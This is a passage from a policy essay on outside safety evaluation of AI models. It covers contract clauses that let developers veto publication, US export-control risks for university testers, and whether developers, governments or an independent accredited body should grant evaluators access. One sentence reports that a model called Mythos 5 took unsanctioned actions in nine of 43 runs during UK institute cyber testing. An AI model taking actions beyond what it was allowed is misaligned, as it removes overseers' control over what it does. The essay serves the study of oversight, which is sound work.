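| Read the draft and comment, with no power to block it | Harmless |
| Delay the paper briefly, solely to protect a patent | Harmless |
| Check the draft solely for confidential information that the company supplied | Harmless |
| Remove any non-public information | Depends on whether this includes the group's own findings |
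| Hold the paper for 90 days while it fixes a flaw | Probably lost until the 90 days are over |
| Remove whatever it considers dangerous | Probably lost until the company clears the results |
| Block the paper for any reason | Lost until the company clears the results |
| Restrict the team to American citizens | Lost |

The third and fourth clauses look similar, but only the third is limited to information the company supplied. If the company sends the group a description of its safety filters, it can ask the group to keep that description out of the paper. But if the group finds through testing that the filters fail on requests in Hindi, that is the group's own result. A company might call both "non-public information," so the contract should define the term.

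It is harder to say whether a model's answers are confidential information or research results. The group produced them by writing the prompts, but the company might argue that everything its model writes is confidential until launch. If the group accepted that, the company could use an otherwise harmless confidentiality clause to remove nearly all the evidence from the paper. The group would do better to have the contract state that answers to its prompts count as research results.

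The timing of a restriction also matters. The group's own decision to withhold attack code isn't retroactive, but a veto in the contract applies before the first test. Under a veto, the results were never free to publish, so the students' first look at the code may already have been a deemed export. If the code needed a license for India or China, the professor could break the law without withholding anything.

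The loss is less serious than it sounds for many findings, because results outside the exclusion don't always need a license. A measurement of how often a model lies, for example, probably doesn't fall under any listed control. The same may be true of most of what METR wrote about Anthropic, so the October veto may have had no practical effect on METR under export law. Once the company approves, the problem also ends for whatever the group then publishes.

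But a university can't know this until its export office checks. The office would need to look at each kind of result, ask about the students' nationalities and perhaps keep some people out of meetings until it had an answer. Researchers with only a week of access can't spare the time for this. Some universities may refuse the contract rather than do these checks.

The rules are more lenient when the government restricts publication than when a company does. An agency could ask the group to remove attack code without affecting the status of the other results, but if a developer with a contractual veto made the same request, all the results would be unprotected until the developer cleared them. This difference makes some sense for export control, since the government protects national security, but less for AI safety, because the developer usually knows more about its model's flaws than the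 government does and can fix them.

The group can avoid the conflict in two ways. It can let the company point out dangerous passages but not block publication, in which case the professor would decide what to leave out. Or it can accept a hold with a fixed end date and treat its results as controlled until then. A hold suits a flaw that the company can fix, but not a permanent danger, because the restriction would end while the danger remained.

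The Commerce Department could also remove the conflict by adding a short safety hold to the reviews it already allows. The hold would need a firm deadline and a narrow purpose. Otherwise a company could call any embarrassing result dangerous and delay its publication, and researchers would be more willing to sign such terms because they would no longer lose their exclusion by doing so.

### Developer, government or independent body

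The terms of access depend heavily on who grants it. There are three realistic candidates, but there is little evidence on the third, an independent body, because none yet has the power to make a developer give researchers access to its models.

| | Independence | Security | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak, since it selects the people who judge its products | Good control over the model, but uneven control over evaluators' accounts | Can decide in a day, but often allows little time for testing |
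| Government | Independent of the company but not of politics | Can use cleared staff and classified systems | Varies, and can stall for reasons unrelated to the research |
| Independent body | Potentially the best, depending on who funds and appoints it | Would probably rely on the developer's systems | Untested, though a law could set deadlines |

Developers have made the most generous offers so far. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its competitors did, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

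Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the task and too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and its October review was critical. The point about revocation is stronger because it applies to any evaluator Anthropic might choose.

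A developer can protect a model better than most outsiders can, since it can keep the weights on its own servers, but it doesn't always manage people's access as well. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, RUSI found no standard procedure for withdrawing access when it drew up its proposals for secure access, so evaluators may keep it indefinitely after they stop needing it.

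Governments don't sell the models, and they can give evaluators secure facilities and classified information about threats. But being good at keeping secrets doesn't guarantee that a government's tests are safe. In the UK institute's testing in July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A government can also have its own reasons to favor or exclude someone. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warned that the June order on Anthropic's models might be only the first step in treating AI development as a security matter. The request three months after the order to keep models from British testers supports that warning, and an evaluator that had criticized the administration would have reason to worry about a secret approval process.

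An independent body could at least take the choice of evaluators away from both. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a version for Britain, in which the AI Security Institute would help write the requirements for testing firms and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them. They mean firms that test AI for the public sector and critical infrastructure, but the same certificate could show developers that an evaluator was competent and careful before a model was ready for testing. That would save days when the testing period is short.

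A developer could still refuse a certified evaluator, so a law would have to require access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for researchers who want platforms' data. But that act allows 30 days in all for objections and rulings, which would be too long for a model due for release in a week. Evaluators would therefore need approval in advance, with only the details of the test left to settle.

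The body would have trouble finding staff who know the technology and have no ties to the industry. It could disclose those ties and keep people out of decisions about companies they had worked for, which is easier for an organization that chooses evaluators than for one that has to do all the testing. The developer could host the tests, so the body would not need its own copy of the model. A government agency with a specific security concern could have a few days to raise it in writing.

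Under that arrangement the university group could apply once, before it had a model in mind. The company would still control the servers and be able to protect the information it supplied. But it could not choose a friendlier group, and the professor would not have to give the company a veto over the paper to get access.
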